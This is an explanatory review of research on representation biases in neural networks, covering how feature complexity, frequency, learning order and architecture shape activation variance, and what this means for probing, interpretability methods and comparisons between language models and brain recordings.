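# Biases in the learned representations of language models, and what they mean for interpreting models and comparing them with the brain

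## Representations, computations and the assumption that connects them

A neural network has a representation bias when its internal activity systematically reflects some properties of its input more strongly than others, and this difference does not match what the properties contribute to the network's behaviour. For example, a network can compute two properties of a sentence equally reliably and use both in its output, while most of its internal activity reflects just one of them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) demonstrated such biases in networks trained on controlled tasks.

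The imbalance matters to interpretability researchers, who examine the numbers inside a language model to find out how it arrives at its output, and to cognitive neuroscientists, who compare the same numbers with brain recordings from people who read or hear the same text. Many standard methods in both fields give most weight to whatever is strongest in the data, so a bias in the network can lead researchers to wrong conclusions.

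### From tokens to activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its first step is a table lookup: every token in the vocabulary has its own row of numbers, a vector, and the model replaces each token with its row. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes two blocks in each layer. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it, so that at any one position

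$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The single numbers in $h_\ell$ are activations, and a large model has thousands of them at every position in every layer.

After the last layer $L$, the model rescales the vector $h_L$, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as $\operatorname{softmax}(W_U \operatorname{LN}(h_L))$, where LN is the rescaling, $W_U$ is the matrix and softmax is the conversion to probabilities.

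An English speaker continues the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", because the verb agrees with "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" is closer. *Under the Hood* (2018), a study of an earlier kind of language model, uses the term "attractor" for the misleading noun in between. To choose the correct verb despite the attractor, a model has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, keep that information available over the intervening words, and match the verb to the subject. If a model reliably gives "are" a higher probability than "is" here, and the reverse after "The key to the cabinet", then its final vectors for the two sentences must differ, because it computes each prediction from the final vector alone.

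A *feature* is a property of the input that can be written as a function of it. For example, whether a sentence's subject is plural is a feature, with $f(I) = 1$ for a plural subject and $0$ for a singular one. The model's *representation* of a sentence is the pattern of activations it produces for that sentence. The simplest way to recover the feature from the representation is a *linear readout*. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and outputs "plural" if the sum exceeds a threshold. A *probe* is a readout that researchers train for this purpose.

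Linear readouts are especially relevant because the model itself computes largely with weighted sums. Its score for "are", for example, is a weighted sum of the rescaled final activations. Information that no weighted sum can extract needs further processing before it is of much use. In their review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the retina as the classic example. Its output contains the information about which object a person is looking at, but only later stages of the visual system make that information linearly readable. They also warn that linearity is a rough stand-in for usability. The criterion is too strict because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, and too lenient because connections between neurons are sparse, so no real neuron can take a weighted sum over the whole population.

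The linear description holds up well for subject number. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) examined BERT, a Google model that fills in blanked-out words. The study used probes to find the directions that carry subject number, then altered the activations along them. In one test, BERT chose the correct verb form 91.7% of the time before the change and the incorrect form 84.6% of the time after it. BERT encoded the number at more than one word, however. In "The author that admires the teacher is happy", it encoded the number both at "author" and at "admires", whose form also shows the subject's number.

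### What a system computes and how it represents it

Lampinen and colleagues define a system's computation as its input-output behaviour, described in terms of features. Their example is a network that labels sentences for whether they contain the word "cake" and whether they are grammatical. If it gets both labels right on new sentences, it computes both features. Lampinen and colleagues deliberately leave the work of determining a feature's value out of the definition. Grammaticality is much harder to determine than the presence of "cake", but the two features have the same *computational role* because the network does the same thing with each value, reporting it through a separate output.

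The distinction is close to one that the vision scientist David Marr drew in 1982 between three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level describes what the system does, the algorithmic level describes which representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level describes which physical parts carry them out. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates the levels with grammar. A computational claim is that a model can complete sentences grammatically, an algorithmic claim is that it first locates the subject, then identifies its number, then picks the verb, and an implementational claim is that particular units encode the number. The fit is imperfect because, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes, neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementational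 levels. The same activations are both variables of the algorithm and parts of the machine.

We can know what a system computes without knowing how it represents anything. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with homomorphic encryption, a family of techniques for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result that would decrypt to exactly what the ordinary calculation gives at that step. Someone inspecting these intermediate results could not read the underlying quantities, although the outcome depends on them. Such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, and similar constraints may push brains and trained networks towards representations that are easier to read, but experiments are needed to establish how far they do so.

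### Interpreting models and comparing them with brains

Interpreting a language model and comparing it with the brain both start with running the model on many sentences and saving the activations, usually one layer at a time. To interpret the model, researchers look for features in the activations and test whether the output depends on them. To compare it with the brain, they present the same sentences to people, record neural activity, and measure how much of the recording they can predict from the activations (the brain score) or how similar the two sets of patterns are. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) explain that the concept of representation appeals to neuroscientists because it links the information inside the brain to the world, and so lets them describe what the brain does at a functional level.

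Three recording methods are common in this work, and they fail in different ways.

- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It covers the whole brain in blocks a few millimetres wide, but the blood response takes several seconds to rise and fall, which blends the responses to neighbouring words, and head movement, breathing and heartbeat add noise.
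- Electrocorticography (ECoG) records voltage from electrodes that surgeons have placed directly on the surface of a patient's brain, usually to treat epilepsy. The signal is comparatively clean and follows activity to the millisecond, but it comes from few people and only from the areas under the electrodes.
- Magnetoencephalography (MEG) picks up the magnetic fields of neural currents from outside the head. It is as fast as ECoG and needs no surgery. The fields are extremely faint, so researchers often average over repetitions, and tracing a signal to its source in the brain is difficult.

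Failing to find a feature in such data is therefore weak evidence that the brain does not represent it. Baker and colleagues point out that information missing from an fMRI signal may still be in the brain, in a form too localised or too brief for the scanner to detect.

### The assumption that variance signals importance

Activations and brain recordings don't show which signals matter, so researchers need a *linking assumption* to infer a computation from a measured representation. The most common one is that a signal's share of the variance is a good proxy for its importance. Variance here is the average squared distance of the activation vectors from their mean, which measures how much the activity changes across inputs.

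A small example shows what the assumption does. Suppose a layer encodes two features of a sentence: whether the subject is plural, $s = \pm 1$, and whether the sentence is a question, $t = \pm 1$. Both values of each feature are equally common, and the features are independent. Let the activation vector be

$$h = 3s\,u + t\,v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length one. The total variance is $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. Subject number accounts for nine tenths of it and the question feature for one tenth. Yet a linear readout along $v$ recovers $t$ without error, and a later layer can make up for the smaller signal with a weight three times as large. The ratio of nine to one contains no information about which feature the output depends on more.

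Several widely used methods would still favour subject number. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions of greatest variance and returns $u$ first. An analyst who keeps only that component retains 90% of the variance but loses the question feature entirely. A linear regression that predicts the activations from subject number alone explains the same 90% and looks nearly complete. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems using the distances between each system's responses to pairs of inputs. In the example, the squared distance is 36 between two sentences that differ only in number and 4 between two that differ only in whether they are questions, so number dominates any comparison based on such distances. Lampinen and colleagues say that representation biases can make the results of all three methods misleading.

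Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, supply terms for the two quantities that are easy to confuse here. They call a response *sensitive* to a feature if one can infer the feature from the response, and *specific* to it if the feature explains most of the changes in the response. With $I$ for the information that feature $s$ and response $r$ share, and $H$ for the total variability of either one in bits,

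$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}.$$

In the example above, the layer is perfectly sensitive to both features. Its specificity is one half for each, because the four equally likely activity patterns carry two bits and each feature supplies one of them. The nine-to-one ratio appears only when we measure variability as variance, which depends on how far apart the patterns are as well as how many there are. Estimating information directly from many continuous activations takes a lot of data, and Pohl and colleagues note that researchers often approximate specificity by the performance of encoding models, which are regressions that predict the response from the features. This usually makes the result depend on variance again.

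There is still a reasonable case for the assumption. The example has no noise, but in real recordings noise makes a weak signal harder to recover, for the experimenter and perhaps for the rest of the brain. Lampinen and colleagues themselves caution against simply ignoring variance. Much of the activity in a network's units is irrelevant to its behaviour. In a small network with two outputs, for example, at most two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect the output, so an analysis that treated every dimension alike would mostly study noise. However, features with equal computational roles can differ greatly in strength inside trained networks, so a weak signal may be noise or may reflect half of the network's computation.

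### When activity counts as a representation of something

In the broad sense used so far, any pattern of activations represents the input that produced it. Saying that a pattern represents subject number is a stronger claim, and researchers disagree about what it requires. In *What are representations for?*, Cao (2022) distinguished four senses of "representation", including neural activity that merely varies with something of interest and a signal that carries information for a user. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argued that being able to decode information from neural activity is not strong evidence that the activity represents that information. They call the opposite view the decoder's dictum.

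Many researchers settle on a pragmatic standard for saying that a system represents a feature. The feature must be reliably decodable from the system's activity, and intervening on that activity must change the system's behaviour in the expected way. Lampinen and colleagues adopt this standard, citing the philosopher Rosa Cao's 2022 article on putting representations to use and a 2022 paper by Ben Baker, Benjamin Lansdell and Konrad Kording. According to Penn Today, the paper by Baker and colleagues found three aspects in neuroscientists' use of the word "representation". If certain neurons fire whenever a mouse sees a predator, their activity correlates with the predator. If the firing also makes the mouse run, it has a causal role. The third aspect is purpose, meaning that the activity exists so that the mouse survives. The pragmatic standard requires correlation and a causal role, but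 not purpose.

BERT's encoding of subject number meets both conditions. So does the encoding of visual motion in the brain's middle temporal area. One can predict the direction of motion from the activity of its neurons, and in experiments that Pohl and colleagues review, electrically stimulating neurons tuned to a direction shifted monkeys' reports towards that direction.

The conditions are not always met together. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested Gemma, a Google language model, on gambling decisions after earlier gains and losses. A linear readout distinguished prompts that described those outcomes as realised (settled rather than still on paper) from prompts that did not, including prompts that weren't used to build it. But pushing the activations along the corresponding direction did not reliably change the risks that Gemma took. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*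 (2025) found both kinds of mismatch in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but swapping in vectors from another image had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

Some authors want to amend the standard. *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (2021), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, Baker, Lansdell and Kording, set two further requirements, that removing the representation should block the behaviour and that the representation's purpose should determine what counts as a misrepresentation. The first is hard to apply to systems that keep the same information in several places, as BERT does, because removing one copy may not block the behaviour. *Representation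 in large language models* (2025) objects to a different proposal, from Harding (2023), under which activations represent a property only relative to a task for which the system uses it. It argues that tying the criteria to single tasks makes the resulting explanations less general.

A more practical difficulty is that researchers can apply the standard only to features they have thought to test. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, they usually choose where to intervene based on regression, clustering or principal component analysis. The intervention can confirm that a strong signal matters, but it doesn't show whether the system also relies on weaker signals that those analyses missed.

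## Measuring how strongly a feature is represented, and what biases it

Feature strength is the share of the variance in a representation that a feature's value explains. Lampinen and colleagues estimate it with a linear regression that predicts the activations from the feature, which is the reverse of what a probe does.

### The formula

The first step is to run the network on a set of inputs, save the activation vector for each, and subtract the average vector, so that only the changes across inputs remain. A regression then finds the weight for each unit that best predicts its activation from the feature's value. The last step applies these weights to inputs that played no part in the fitting and compares the errors with the total variance:

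$$R^2_f = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(I) - W f(I)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(I)\rVert^2}$$

Here $h(I)$ is the centred activation vector for input $I$, $f(I)$ is the feature's centred value, $W$ holds the fitted weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test inputs. The fraction is the residual variance divided by the total variance. A feature that completely determines the activations scores 1, and an irrelevant one scores about 0. On new inputs, a regression that has fitted a chance pattern can do worse than predicting the average, so $R^2$ can fall below zero.

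In the earlier example, $h = 3s\,u + t\,v$, the best prediction of $h$ from subject number $s$ is $3s\,u$. The residual $t\,v$ has variance 1 out of a total of 10, so $R^2_s = 0.9$. The best prediction from the question feature $t$ leaves a variance of 9, so $R^2_t = 0.1$.

For any feature with two values, the formula reduces in large samples to

$$R^2_f = \frac{p(1-p)\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0\rVert^2}{\text{total variance}}$$

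where $p$ is the share of inputs that have the first value, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activation vectors for the two values. In the example, the averages for plural and singular subjects lie 6 apart, which gives $\tfrac14 \cdot 36 = 9$ out of 10. Feature strength therefore depends on how far apart the two averages are and on how evenly the test inputs divide between the two values. The success of a probe depends on whether the two groups of vectors overlap, which is a different matter.

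If two features are correlated, the measure counts the same variance toward both. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this by building datasets in which the features are statistically independent. In natural text, features may not be independent. Questions, for example, may differ from statements in length and vocabulary as well as in form.

### An easy and a hard feature in one network

The central experiment used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network in which every unit computes a weighted sum of all the units in the layer before it and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The network had four hidden layers, of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. It read a vector of zeros and ones (32 of them according to the paper's main text, 64 according to its appendix) and reported two features through separate outputs:

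$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The easy feature is the value of a single input. The hard feature is 1 when an odd number of four other inputs are 1. The remaining inputs are noise that the network has to learn to ignore. Changing any one of the four inputs always reverses the hard feature, so knowing three or fewer of them doesn't help predict it. In the main runs, the researchers copied the easy feature across four inputs so that both features involved the same number of inputs. With a single copy, the results were similar, but the gap between the features was slightly smaller.

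Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained ten networks from different random starting weights, each on 4,096 examples. Both outputs reached perfect accuracy on held-out inputs. The researchers measured the 64 units of the penultimate layer. The network computes each answer from these units with a separate linear readout, so both features have the same computational role there. They reported that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in this layer and the hard feature for around 5%. Much of the rest comes from the noise inputs and from other combinations of the inputs $W$ to $Z$.

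Even before training, a linear probe could already decode the easy feature from the network's penultimate layer with at least 98% accuracy. Once training began, the networks learned the easy feature almost immediately, but its variance kept growing long afterwards. That variance grew fastest while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest, so learning the hard feature made the easy one more dominant.

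Among the 64 units tracked through training in one network, those that ended up carrying most of the information about the hard feature had started out carrying the most about the easy one. Their response to the easy feature grew as they came to represent the hard one. An analyst who labelled each unit with the feature that best explained its activity would therefore label most of the units "easy", including many that the network needs for the hard output. The hard feature was also represented more sparsely, in that a decoder trained to read it relied on fewer units than one trained to read the easy feature.

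A feature's strength depends on what else the network learns. In MLPs trained on four features at once, drawn from five levels of difficulty, each additional easy feature reduced the share of the others, and additional hard features increased the share of the simpler ones. Features of intermediate difficulty, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, strengthened simpler features and weakened equally hard or harder ones. Comparing a feature's strength in two networks is therefore informative only if the networks compute similar sets of features.

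### Two causes of the gap

One possible cause of the gap is that the network learns the easy feature first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks to master the hard feature before adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature soon overtook the hard one and was still more strongly represented at the end of training. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, because networks learn it first anyway.

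The other cause is that a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent. For example, exclusive or (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and a network with two hidden units can compute it in different ways. One network might use a unit for "$X$ or $Y$" and a unit for "$X$ and $Y$", and subtract the second from the first. Another might use a unit for "$X$ but not $Y$" and a unit for "$Y$ but not $X$", and add them.

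| $X$ | $Y$ | XOR | Units "or", "and" | Units "only $X$", "only $Y$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The two networks give identical outputs but discard different information. The first has the same activations for the input pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so its hidden layer doesn't show which input was on. The second has different activations for those two pairs but the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1). So no transformation, linear or nonlinear, can turn one hidden layer into the other without error. Linear features don't vary in this way, because all the natural ways of encoding a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation.

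This variety lowers the measured strength of a nonlinear feature. If all four inputs in the table are equally common, the total variance of each hidden layer is 0.375. The average vectors for XOR = 1 and XOR = 0 differ by 0.5 on each unit, so XOR explains $\tfrac14 \cdot (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.125$ of this variance. Its $R^2$ is one third in both networks, even though both hidden layers only compute XOR. The other two thirds of the variance reflect how each network computes it. A single unit that copied a linear feature would have an $R^2$ of 1.

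To capture this hidden share, the researchers replaced the hard feature in the regression with a label for each pattern its inputs can form. XOR has four patterns and the hard feature has sixteen. Any function of the relevant inputs is a weighted sum of these labels, so the regression counts every encoding that depends only on those inputs. In the two XOR networks, it would explain all the variance.

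In the trained MLPs, counting all the patterns did not close the gap when the network had learned both features together. When the network had learned the hard feature first and the researchers also counted all its patterns, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature scored slightly higher. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the two causes together account for the gap.

However, the pattern count can overstate how much variance the network uses to compute the hard feature, because it includes all variance related to the four inputs. Before training, when the network could not yet compute the hard feature, these patterns already explained more variance than the easy feature did. The count is therefore better read as an upper limit. It also requires the analyst to know which inputs matter and to list every pattern they can form, which is impractical for a language model or a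 brain.

### Simplicity bias and the order of learning

Networks tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, or instead of them, which is called *simplicity bias*. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an early demonstration by Shah and colleagues (2020), in which each input showed a handwritten 0 or 1 beside a picture of a car or a truck. Either picture was enough to determine the label. The networks relied entirely on the digit, so swapping the vehicle did not change their predictions. Neither larger networks nor several standard remedies helped. Also in 2020, Hermann and Lampinen found that colour, which networks learn easily, tends to dominate when several visual features predict a label.

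In these studies the features compete, and a network can ignore one without making errors. In the MLP experiment each feature has its own output, so the network has to learn both. The newer finding is that an imbalance persists in the activations even after the network has learned both equally well.

Linear networks, whose layers only compute weighted sums, have a precise theory of learning order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) summarises the classical result that gradient descent, starting from small weights, learns one component of the task at a time, beginning with the one for which inputs and outputs vary together most strongly. Learning a component takes time proportional to $1/s$, where $s$ measures that joint variation, because training first has to leave a region where the error barely changes. The easy feature is such a component, but the hard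 one isn't, because it is uncorrelated with every single input and a purely linear network could never compute it.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should study how models develop during training, reviews evidence that nonlinear networks first learn differences between class averages, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later patterns that involve more inputs. On that account, networks should learn the hard feature late, because its inputs are related to the answer only when all four are taken together.

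The same paper raises another possibility, that networks favour patterns that occur often and simple patterns happen to be common in the data we collect. The MLP experiment is partial evidence against this, because the easy feature still dominated when both values of each feature were equally frequent. But frequency and simplicity are difficult to separate completely. In that experiment, each value of the easy feature occurs in half of the examples, while each of the sixteen patterns behind the hard feature occurs in one example in sixteen.

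Researchers also disagree about what "simple" means. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists definitions that include the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary, the number of parameters a network needs, how well a linear probe can read the feature before training, and the length of the shortest program that computes it. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) also describes several of the definitions in use as not equivalent. The choice of definition matters little for the MLP experiment, because the hard feature requires a larger network, longer training and more examples. But different definitions could rank features of natural text, such as irony and verb tense, in different orders.

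Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the bias as a trade-off between the length of the learned rule's description and the length of the description of the data it fails to predict. A complicated rule gives a shorter total description once there is enough data for its better predictions to outweigh its length. The theory matched the features that networks selected on a partly synthetic benchmark. But it concerns which features a network uses, and when the labels require both features, as in the MLP experiment, any accurate rule has to include both.

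### Frequency, position and the number of possible answers

A feature's frequency, like its complexity, affects how strongly it is represented. In a further MLP experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. Within each pair, one feature had the value 1 in half of the examples and the other in a tenth. The networks learned all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than common features of the same difficulty. The researchers attribute this to common features receiving more updates during training, which leads the network to learn them earlier.

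Part of this difference comes from the measure itself. The test inputs had the same imbalance as the training inputs, and the factor $p(1-p)$ in the formula for two-valued features is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a split of one to nine. Even if a network kept the two averages equally far apart for both features, the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance as the evenly split one. Comparing the distances between the averages, or measuring strength on a balanced set of inputs, would separate this effect of the formula from any effect of training.

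The other experiments used transformers with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answers one after another. They used 128 datasets of random letter strings. For each dataset, a transformer had to report eight features in a random order, each about a different stretch of the string. Four features indicated whether a stretch of one to four letters matched a target exactly, three indicated whether all but one letter matched in a stretch of two to four, and one indicated whether the number of matching letters in a stretch of four was odd.

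In the encoder's last layer, no feature explained much of the variance, but features that involved more letters explained more of it and more complex features explained less. In the decoder's last layer, measured when the model output each feature, simple features again explained more variance than complex ones. Features that came earlier in the model's output also generally explained more variance there, but output order had little effect in the encoder. When the researchers introduced the features one at a time during training, the ranking in the encoder barely changed after the first few, which further suggests that early learning has a lasting effect.

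Different parts of the same model can represent different features most strongly. In one task, transformers read strings of correctly nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep, and reported five properties. The strongest feature in the encoder's last layer was the maximum depth of nesting, while in the decoder's last layer it was the type of the first bracket, which requires no analysis of the nesting. The models did not master every property, but a run's accuracy on a property showed no clear relation to how much variance that property explained.

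The setting closest to natural language was a small grammar that generated English sentences with nested or successive clauses. The transformers' outputs were the type of structure, the tense, the tone (positive, neutral or negative), which nouns filled particular roles, and whether those nouns were plural. Structure dominated the encoder's representations. In the decoder's last layer, the identity of the nouns was represented much more strongly than whether they were plural, and tone, which had three possible values, was represented more strongly than tense, which had two.

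Lampinen and colleagues attribute the pattern in the decoder to the number of possible answers, since each answer has its own output score. Measuring by variance again contributes to the pattern. If each answer were represented by a vector of length one, perpendicular to all the others, a feature with $k$ equally common values would contribute a variance of $1 - 1/k$, which is 0.5 for two values and 0.9 for ten. Grammatical number, the feature in the earlier example of verb agreement, has only two values in English, so a small share of the variance is weak evidence that a model neglects it.

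Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is more indirect. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) examined facts such as which city is the capital of a country. Whether the model encoded the relation linearly correlated strongly with how often the two names appeared together in the training text. This agrees with the effect of prevalence in the small networks, but the study is correlational and measured linear encoding rather than share of variance.

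*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) applies the findings of Lampinen and colleagues to the language a text is written in. It proposes that a model encodes language identity strongly when it is easy to recognise and helps predict the answer. A strong encoding can be harmful because a model that keeps its representations of different languages apart may fail to recall in one language a fact it learned in another.

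### Exceptions from architecture and training

The clearest exception comes from image models. Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture, to report the colour, texture and shape of an object, with ten possible values for each. Standard convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, as expected, since it can be read from a single pixel of the object. But ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections, represented shape most strongly. A residual connection adds a block's result to its input, as in the layers of a transformer. ResNets also learned colour first and shape last, and colour briefly dominated their activations before shape overtook it.

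The researchers suggest that residual connections favour features that a network must gather from a large area. The transformer encoders fit this idea, since they also have residual connections and favoured features that spanned more letters or depended on the nesting of the whole string. MLPs with residual connections showed the usual preference for the easy feature, but their inputs have no spatial layout, so one feature can't extend further than another.

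Small changes to the task can reverse the preference for shape. The preference weakened when the ResNets had to sort each property into two groups instead of ten. When the pictures also contained two irrelevant objects, the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. The architecture alone is therefore not enough to predict which feature will dominate. A more stable result was that, when pictures contained three objects, both kinds of network represented the properties of one object more strongly than whether the other two matched, at least before the final classifier layers.

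A second exception involves the *optimizer*, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. The main MLP experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest such rule. Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, gave a similarly large gap. But with moderate dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, networks trained with Adam represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one, while those trained with SGD still represented the easy one more strongly. The reversal appeared only at the very end of training. When the networks were 90 to 95% accurate on the hard feature, they still represented the easy one more strongly.

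Transformers trained with dropout on the letter strings kept the usual bias throughout. Lampinen and colleagues expect large models to behave the same way, because developers train them on complex tasks and usually stop well before complete convergence. The experiments didn't test this on large models.

Other studies also find that optimizers differ, but they measure the networks' behaviour. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained small networks to separate clusters of points and found that gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while Adam learned a more accurate curved one. But without dropout, Adam did not remove the gap in variance in the MLPs. So an optimizer can help a network use complex features without making them strong in its activations.

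Dragutinović and colleagues studied Muon, a newer optimizer used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, among others. In their analysis of linear networks, a simplified version of Muon learns all components of a task at the same speed instead of one after another. They then trained image networks on handwritten digits, each with a bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. When the two cues disagreed, networks trained with SGD mostly followed the digit, while those trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. If learning order contributes to representation bias, Muon should reduce it. However, the researchers measured only which cue determined the answer, because they saw no clear way to extract the strength of each feature from the model.

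Architecture also affects how readily a network learns hard features. Paren trained MLPs and transformers to report whether an unknown half of the bits in a string contained an odd number of ones. The transformers did better than the MLPs with noisy labels but worse with long strings, and the MLPs improved steadily with more data. Paren attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. But the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularisation, so architecture may not be the only reason.

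### Whether "bias" is the right word

The difference in strength between the easy and the hard feature is arguably not a bias, because it reflects the different computations they require. Strength also has consequences for the network. For instance, the hard output takes a smaller change to the activations to flip than the easy one, so disturbances may affect it more easily.

A weakly represented feature is also at a disadvantage when a new model learns from the same representation. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of finished MLPs to predict a label that both features predicted equally well, then tested them on inputs where the two features disagreed. When the features predicted the label only weakly, the classifiers relied on both about equally. As the features became more predictive, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one.

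Lampinen and colleagues accept that the differences are real and express some sympathy with the objection. They reply that common analyses still lead researchers to wrong conclusions, whatever one calls the differences. They had conceded earlier that determining a feature's value could count as part of its computational role. The two features would then have different roles, but an analyst who ranked them by variance would still overlook half of the network's output.

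The function a network computes does not alone determine which feature it represents more strongly. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this for linear networks with one hidden layer, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations but not the outputs. In the example with subject number and questions, $Q$ could stretch the question direction by a factor of nine while the readout divides it by nine. The layer would then become $3s\,u + 9t\,v$, and the question feature would explain $81/90$, or 90%, of the variance.

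Braun and colleagues show that requiring these equivalent networks to be robust to noise in their weights restricts their hidden representations to ones that reflect the task, whereas requiring accurate generalisation or robustness to noisy inputs does not. They found the same in simulations of nonlinear networks. In the linear networks that solve a task exactly with the smallest weights, the training data fully determine how similar the hidden representations of different inputs are. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a component that contributes a variance of $s^2$ to the output of such a network has a variance of $s$ in the hidden layer.

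In that special case, variance does indicate importance, at least for ranking the components. This doesn't explain the gap in the MLPs, where the easy and hard features differed in strength by a factor of about ten even though both outputs were binary and equally balanced. Two linear features with equal effects on the output would have equal strength in the smallest-weight network.

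## Testing a feature with probes and interventions

Feature strength measures how much of a layer's activity reflects a feature, but not whether the model uses that feature. To test use, researchers usually train a probe to read the feature from the activations, then change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

### Choosing a layer and a position

A probe usually reads one activation vector, so the analyst must choose which layer and token to take it from. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) trains a separate probe at each layer, typically on the last token before the model continues the text. The model computes its next prediction at that token, so information from earlier words can affect the prediction only if it reaches that token.

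A probe's result applies only to the place that was probed. BERT, for example, can encode a subject's number at more than one word. An analyst who probes only one of those words misses any other copy, and may be puzzled if removing the first copy doesn't change the verb BERT predicts.

Searching many places can also mislead, because the best score is partly due to luck. With 30 layers and 20 positions, for example, there are 600 possible probes. The analyst should therefore choose the place on one set of examples and report the score on another. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) was stricter. Before training the small language models used to confirm its result, the researchers fixed the main place of intervention and chose 512 test cases per model by a rule that ignored the models' answers.

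### Training the probe and comparing it with baselines

For a feature with two values, the usual probe is a logistic regression:

$$\hat f(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ holds one weight per activation, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. The analyst then measures accuracy on inputs that the probe has not seen. This accuracy can be misleading if near-duplicates appear in both the training and test data. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) pairs each question about whether one thing causes another with the same question in reverse, and keeps each pair together on one side of every split.

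A probe can also succeed by memorising words. A probe for parts of speech, for example, can learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb" without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a baseline called a *control task*, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

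Hewitt and Liang tested two part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a language model that reads text one word at a time with recurrent networks instead of transformer layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, since the probe could do nearly as well with arbitrary labels. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

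Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticised control tasks for not resembling language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule scores worse on this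 measure, even if it ends up accurate.

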